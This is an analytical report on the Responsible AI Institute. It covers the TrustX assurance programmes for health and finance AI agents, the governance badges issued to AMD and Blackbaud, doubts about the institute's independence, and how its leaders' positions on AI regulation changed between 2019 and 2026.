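The Responsible AI Institute announced TrustX Health, a programme meant to verify, test and monitor AI agents in health and care, on 9 December 2025. The institute's partners were the University of Cambridge's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab, the health charity The King's Fund, and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, which helps the health service in south-east England adopt new technology. The institute describes the programme as live and runs a working group for it, but does not appear to have published results for any health care agent.

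TrustX for Finance followed on 15 June 2026. The Responsible AI Institute (2026) planned a sandbox, a closed environment where banks could test agents before letting them handle real money. The programme also extends TrustX to agents that companies buy from suppliers and to internal systems that other agents can reach. Paul Dongha of NatWest chairs the initiative, and Samuel Assefa of U.S. Bank chairs its working group. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance*, both banks are contributing live uses of AI agents.

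The most useful part for outsiders is an open registry. The institute has promised to keep its classification rules, basic links to other standards and sample agent profiles free and openly licensed. A bank's regulator, or a critic, could then apply the rules to an agent and compare the results. Each bank, however, keeps ownership of its own test records.

The Responsible AI Institute scheduled a 25-minute demonstration of the sandbox for its annual event on 23 October 2026. In it, an agent that approves insurance claims would go through the whole TrustX process. Even if the demonstration went as planned, it would be weak evidence that the process catches dangerous agents, because the institute designed the demonstration itself.

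The TrustX Assurance Lab is meant to provide stronger evidence. The Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced it on 10 November as an independent, vendor-neutral environment for testing whether agents stay within set limits. It could fill the largest gap in TrustX, which is that Liu and colleagues applied their rules only to typical profiles, not to actual agents. The lab had published no results by early December, which is understandable less than a month after its launch. For now, the classification method is the only part of TrustX that outsiders can examine in detail.

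### AMD and Blackbaud

AMD earned the institute's Organizational AI Governance Verification Badge, probably around September 2026. The badge is based on the Organizational Maturity Assessment (OMA), which looks at how a company governs AI as a whole. The institute said the assessment covered AMD's governance frameworks, internal accountability and alignment with global standards. Saxena called the result "a strong signal to the market".

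The institute's announcement includes no score, list of controls or description of the evidence. It does not name the assessors or mention any weaknesses that AMD had to correct. Readers can conclude that the institute judged AMD's governance good enough for a badge, but they cannot tell how good it had to be. The badge does not cover any particular AMD chip or AI model.

Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, published a little more. Ren Nunes, who manages data and AI governance there, announced two badges in *Blackbaud Reinforces Its Responsible AI Approach With Independent Certifications*. The Generative AI Foundation Badge applies to all the company's generative AI products. For the Responsible AI Foundation Badge, the institute assessed 74 controls covering the development and use of Blackbaud's machine learning models. The institute drew these controls from ISO/IEC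 42001, Google's responsible AI practices, the US government's voluntary AI risk framework and an engineering standard on ethics in system design.

The most specific result available is the number of controls, 74. Nunes did not report how many of them Blackbaud passed at the first attempt, whether it had to pass them all or how the institute chose them from a library of more than 1,000. Nunes also reported no error rates, tests for bias or other measurements of how the products behave. The published account mostly concerns how Blackbaud manages AI, and a charity could not use it to judge whether a particular feature gives accurate answers. Nunes did write that the badge "measures practice rather than intent", and assessors may well have looked at working systems.

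Blackbaud was also seeking verification of its agentic AI. The title of a case study that the Responsible AI Institute published in November 2026 implies that it succeeded. Blackbaud has reported that the institute named it an "Outstanding Organization" at its RAISE Awards. The award may not have influenced the assessment, but the institute would look more impartial if it did not give prizes to companies it assesses.

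### "We issue badges, not certifications"

Nunes called the badges "certifications" throughout, and a charity reading the announcement could easily have assumed that an accredited certifier had approved Blackbaud's AI. The company was following the institute's language. In August 2026 the institute's page on the badges still described RAISE Pathways as a "certification program" with four "certification levels". The Responsible AI Institute's older *Frequently asked questions* page went further, describing the institute's assessments as "independent and accredited" and saying that the institute "certifies AI systems".

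By December 2026 the Responsible AI Institute had a different answer on its home page: "We issue badges, not certifications." The institute had been talking mainly about badges since February 2025, but it probably added the explicit denial after August 2026, unless the two pages contradicted each other for a while. It gave no reason. It may have wanted to avoid confusion with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that accredited firms now issue, though that is a guess.

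The new wording is more accurate. It also means the institute no longer claims the outside check its original plan depended on. Under that plan, a separate firm, supervised by a national body, would have issued the certificates.

### Is the institute independent?

The institute trains and assesses the same organisations that pay it dues. Its reply that it has no vendor agenda or consulting practice has some merit. An assessor that also sells consulting has a reason to find faults, because it can charge for fixing them, whereas the institute mostly provides its guidance through membership. But the reply does not address the incentive for an assessor that depends on dues to overlook faults so that members stay.

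The Responsible AI Institute also has more to sell than the reply suggests. In July 2026 its *Practical support for responsible AI governance* promised "no commercial stake in your AI systems", while offering to license TrustX to consultancies and software platforms, which could then sell "RAI Institute-confirmed assurance" to their own clients. The institute therefore gains when more companies use its standard. Its classification rules put many agents in the High tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation, which the institute provides. There is no sign that it wrote the rules to sell validation, and caution about AI agents is easy to defend on its merits, but an independent scheme owner would have avoided this conflict of interest.

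Saxena's position adds to the problem. On a panel in PwC's *TEDAI San Francisco 2025*, he introduced himself as both the institute's founder and the chief executive of his fifth startup. Large members also have influence, since executives of two banks that expect to use AI agents lead the programme setting the rules for those agents. Their knowledge probably makes the rules more practical, and industry experts help write most technical standards. But the banks also stand to gain from rules that are easy to meet.

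Most of the public support for the institute's independence comes from members. Aisha Taikhelshi of KPMG credits the institute with the "independent verification we needed" to show clients and regulators, and Cal Al-Dhubaib of Further says that having a third party verify its AI systems "changed the conversation with our board". These comments are fair evidence that members find the service useful, but they do little to show that it is impartial, because both companies benefit when others trust the institute's judgement.

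There appears to be no detailed outside criticism of the badges either, perhaps because few people outside the institute's membership have had reason to examine them. The closest is *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. The group warned that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", but it was writing about AI assessment in general and did not single out the institute. The institute could answer much of that concern by publishing its pass marks, the number of applicants that fail and at least one full assessment report.

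## What its leaders said about AI regulation, 2019 to 2026

Before Ashley Casovan worked on a voluntary mark for AI, she worked in the Canadian government, where she led the development of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive took effect in 2019 and binds federal departments but not companies. A department that wants to use software to make or support decisions about people must first complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that ATB later used in the Canadian pilot. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

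Casovan listed the directive's main measures in *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice* (2021), the Responsible AI Institute's slides for a talk, which California's Department of Technology put on its website. The measures include peer review, notice to the people affected, human involvement, explanations, testing and formal approval before a department starts using the system. Several of them also appear in the questions of the institute's certification scheme.

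When AI Global launched its certification project in late 2020, Casovan argued that high-level, non-binding principles were "simply not enough given the scope, scale, and complexity of these tools". Her partner in the project, Gillian Hadfield, said in the same Schwartz Reisman Institute announcement that the need for "clear, objective regulations" had never been more urgent. Hadfield was asking for regulation, but the certification mark Casovan was offering would bind only the companies that applied for it. The mark would still have improved on principles, because someone outside each company would have checked that company's claims.

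In her 2021 slides, Casovan noted that clear regulations were not yet in place and that rules "don't solve everything", though they help people know what to do. She did not present certification as a replacement for law. She named regulators and government buyers among the audiences for the certification mark, so she may have expected public bodies to give it some force.

### Two proposed laws, 2022

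By mid-2022 the Responsible AI Institute was connecting certification to the European Union's proposed AI Act. In its post about the Canadian pilot, the institute pointed out that the Act set requirements according to risk, for example for software used in human resources. The proposal relied on conformity assessments before a system reached the market and while it was in use. A company that had been through the institute's assessment would presumably find the legal one easier. Casovan said the pilot would give organisations clear guidance in line with "emerging regulations and standards" and existing human rights law.

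Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had a much smaller part in the argument. The Responsible AI Institute mentioned the bill in June 2022, the month the government introduced it, as one of several major developments in regulation, but did not explain how a certificate would help a company comply.

The argument about the EU was reasonable but limited. The AI Act as adopted lets the makers of most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, do their own conformity assessments. Where it requires an outside assessor, a national authority must have designated that assessor. The institute's certification could have helped a company collect its evidence, but it would not have counted as the legal assessment.

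The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### Generative AI and the US order, 2023 and 2024

While still executive director, Casovan joined a panel of experts who vote on statements about responsible AI. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Ashley Casovan*, she strongly agreed that most companies' programmes were unprepared for generative AI, and added that most companies lacked strong programmes for any kind of AI. She recommended that companies take the same steps as for older systems: understand the possible harm, choose measures such as standards to reduce it, and monitor the system throughout its life. She did not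 call for a new law on generative AI.

Seth Dobrin, the institute's president from November 2022, also looked mainly to industry. He hoped to set a de facto standard, and that depended on companies choosing to adopt it, whatever lawmakers did.

The Responsible AI Institute welcomed the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, calling it "a defining moment for the future of AI" in *The Rise of Responsible AI*. The order required developers of high-risk systems to give the government their safety test results before release, and it told federal agencies to set standards for testing, according to the law firm Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration*. The institute's praise looks generous in hindsight, since even the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, which criticizes deregulation, judged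 that the order had limited impact. It still called the order the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI.

Var Shankar made the most detailed policy proposal of any of the institute's leaders, probably in early 2024, when he was executive director. His proposal concerned the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 group of wealthy democracies had published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* proposed that governments copy the way they fight money laundering.

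The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and it now has 40 members, including China. The FATF issues recommendations, and each country sets up a financial intelligence unit to investigate suspicious transactions. The FATF periodically assesses every member and puts those that fall short on a "grey list" or "black list", which can reduce the flow of money into their economies. Shankar proposed that the new national AI safety institutes and the European AI Office take a role like that of the intelligence units, and that banks and other organisations in each sector share information about AI incidents.

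Shankar acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that blacklisting works because countries need foreign money, and AI has no obvious equivalent. He suggested that governments might restrict access to advanced AI or cloud computing in countries where its use was risky, but said the G7 would first need to agree on much more, including data protection. Without some penalty, the code would remain the kind of non-binding text that Casovan had criticised in 2020.

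Political support for the safety institutes also weakened soon afterwards. By February 2025 the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration was preparing to cut the American institute, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025).

Shankar was less keen on adding rules for their own sake. He warned in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Var Shankar* that companies could get lost in "overlapping requirements and controls". According to GRC World Forums, he had joined Enzai, a company that helps organisations comply with AI laws, by October 2024, when he was due to speak on US regulation at an industry event. His views from then on do not represent the institute.

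In *Demystifying the AI Assurance Landscape*, a staff article probably from late 2024, Gazula reports that the institute also took part in consultations on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but does not say what it proposed. Casovan's 2021 slides list a report from an earlier consultation, on UNESCO's recommendations for AI.

Gazula's article, which is more revealing about certification, calls regulation a "natural driver" of assurance, the general term for checks that give outsiders confidence in a system, but says companies cannot wait for a "gold standard" law. Gazula also warns that accreditation, though good for credibility, can take a long time and make a scheme slow to adapt, and says companies will probably combine several kinds of assessment instead of relying on a certificate alone. The institute changed its strategy soon afterwards, and Gazula's reasoning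 supports the view that slow accreditation was part of the reason.

### The February 2025 statement

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A month later, the institute cited the revocation and the EU's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive as signs of "a shift away from oversight", which it said was pushing businesses to adopt AI without adequate safeguards. Manoj Saxena told Tech Brew much the same and added that companies risked severe reputational damage if their systems made prominent mistakes or showed bias.

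The statement was fair about the United States but less complete about Europe. The abandoned proposal would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI, but the AI Act, which imposed much broader duties, remained law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, said the aim was to cut red tape and improve competitiveness. In a 2025 article, Nicole McCaffrey, the institute's head of strategy and marketing, treated the liability rules as part of the AI Act, though they were a separate proposal.

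Jeff Easley described the change as a move "from advocacy to action" that would help members use AI responsibly "without stifling innovation". The latter phrase also fitted the new political mood in Washington. The institute still planned some policy work, promising a new advisory board that would cover the regulation of AI agents, among other subjects.

Saxena made a longer case in his own article, starting from a research paper, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. In his summary, the paper identified three needs: knowledge of when and how to intervene, evidence about which approaches work, and better tools for verification, security and compliance. He argued that governance had usually reacted to problems after they occurred, and that audits and monitoring could catch them earlier. He said this mattered most for agents that could move money or enter sensitive systems without a person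 watching.

His argument supports building tools, but it is a weaker reason to turn away from policy. By his own summary, the first of the three needs includes deciding when to regulate. Better tests are useful to regulators partly because regulators can require companies to pass them.

### Saxena on governments and AI agents

Saxena spoke more freely on a panel he moderated at the 2025 TEDAI conference in San Francisco, where he appeared as chief executive of Trustwise and gave his personal views rather than the institute's. PwC released the recording in February 2026 as *How do you govern AI globally?*

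He told the audience that only enforcement and disasters had ever made technology safer, and that "clearly enforcement is stepping back". He likened this to governments letting companies jump out of a plane and stitch their parachutes on the way down, and said companies therefore needed to "regulate themselves more". He also compared AI to chemicals, which are harmless in toothpaste but need special handling in a nuclear plant, and gave the EU AI Act credit for ruling out certain uses.

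When asked what Washington should do, Saxena said it should set clear and fair frameworks for "what good looks like", which could be targets rather than regulations. He said it should also encourage more collaboration between industry and government and, as the biggest buyer of technology, change its procurement so that start-ups could compete. The procurement change would help companies like his own, although government buying is also one of the few ways to reward safer products without passing a law.

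Saxena's first request, for a target that nobody would enforce, seems to conflict with his view that only enforcement and disasters have changed behaviour in the past. If that view is right, the target should not achieve much. He could answer that buyers would enforce it by refusing products that fell short, which is also how certification is supposed to work.

In Brave's *AI That Acts*, a podcast recorded shortly before the institute launched TrustX Health in December 2025, the interviewer asked Saxena whether AI agents might need accreditation or become regulated entities. He replied "absolutely" but went on to discuss only accreditation and ratings. He predicted a "LinkedIn for agents" that would list their credentials and compared the institute's planned trust score for health care agents to a consumer credit score. He did not say what a government should require of an agent.

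His institute took a similar position when it launched TrustX for Finance in June 2026. Saxena argued that banks could not approve autonomous AI "using governance models built for static systems" and that the industry needed a shared way to classify risk and prove that controls worked. The institute promised evidence that banks could show to regulators, but did not ask for new legislation.

The Responsible AI Institute's *Building Trust in Autonomous Finance Through Industry Collaboration* described a choice between "fragmented self-attestation" and shared standards with independent assurance. Another of the institute's articles called for "rules of the road", meaning common definitions, safety standards and testing methods, before autonomous finance grew. The institute had prepared companies in 2022 for rules that governments were writing, but by 2026 it was inviting banks to help write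 the rules.

### Would companies pay for assessment without a law?

Most of these statements rest on the argument that assessment is useful whether or not a law exists. An assessor can turn a law's general duty into specific questions and help a company show that it has complied. If there is no law, companies can agree on good practice early, and legislators may later adopt what works.

One objection is that fewer companies will volunteer once a law seems less likely. The working group behind the institute's certification project accepted much of this in 2024, when it called on governments to favour or require certified systems. Natasha Allen, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, said on Saxena's panel that with no incentive or requirement, everyone had to act "very altruistic".

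There is little evidence of demand for certification. Casovan's 2021 slides report a survey with 80 responses, in which 22 organisations said they wanted products certified. That shows some interest before any broad AI law existed, but the respondents were probably already interested in the project, and saying yes did not commit them to anything. The institute's latest published revenue figures are from before the US revocation, so they cannot show whether demand continued after it.

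Legal pressure also continued in the United States in 2025. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed, leaving companies with "gaps, overlaps, and uncertainties", according to *AI Governance at a Crossroads* (2025) from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. In December 2025 President Trump signed another order. Kennedys, a member of the institute, explained in *A short primer on President Trump’s executive order* that it prepared the federal government to challenge state laws and withhold money from states that pursued them. Companies that expect that effort to succeed have a reason to wait, while others may want evidence ready in case it fails.

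McCaffrey defended assessment in *The AI Governance Gap*, arguing that looser rules do not protect a company from lawsuits, security failures or angry customers, and that governments may tighten the rules again. A company that had kept up its controls would then not have to rush to comply. This is a good reason to manage AI carefully but a weaker reason to pay an outsider, since a company can keep its own records and test its own systems.

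Jenn Kosar, who leads PwC's US AI assurance business, came closer to answering that point on the panel. She said large, mature companies reported better returns and more satisfied customers from strong controls, and that a voluntary outside check would let a company of any size show others what it had done. She also expected big companies in each sector to agree on minimum standards where none of them gained from competing, as banks had done on cybersecurity. But she acknowledged that start-ups building some of the riskier products often had neither the money nor the motivation. Kosar's business sells assurance, and the companies themselves reported the returns she cited. Another panellist, Eva Nahari, acknowledged that the responsible companies she met might be a biased sample because they were the ones willing to talk.

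The World Economic Forum (2026), the institute's partner in the original working group, also wants companies to move from periodic checks to "continuous assurance". But it pairs this with standard incident reporting and legal protection for companies that disclose problems early. Those measures need governments, so it is arguing for assessment alongside law.

The institute has a financial interest in AI regulation, because a law requiring independent assessment would bring it customers. In 2022 it argued that companies needed assessment because regulation was coming. Since 2025 it has argued that they need it because regulation is being scaled back, and has used the absence of assessment laws as a reason to join. Both arguments can be right, since careless use of AI causes harm under any law. But because the institute draws the same conclusion from opposite events, it should offer other evidence,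 such as fewer failures among the companies it has assessed.

The Responsible AI Institute's best answer to stalled AI legislation may be its choice of finance and health care. Older laws already let bank supervisors ask how a bank controls an AI agent. The institute tells banks that having a responsible AI policy "no longer answers a supervisory question". If that is right, demand in banking could hold up without new AI laws. The older laws are much less help in selling voluntary assessment to an unregulated software company.
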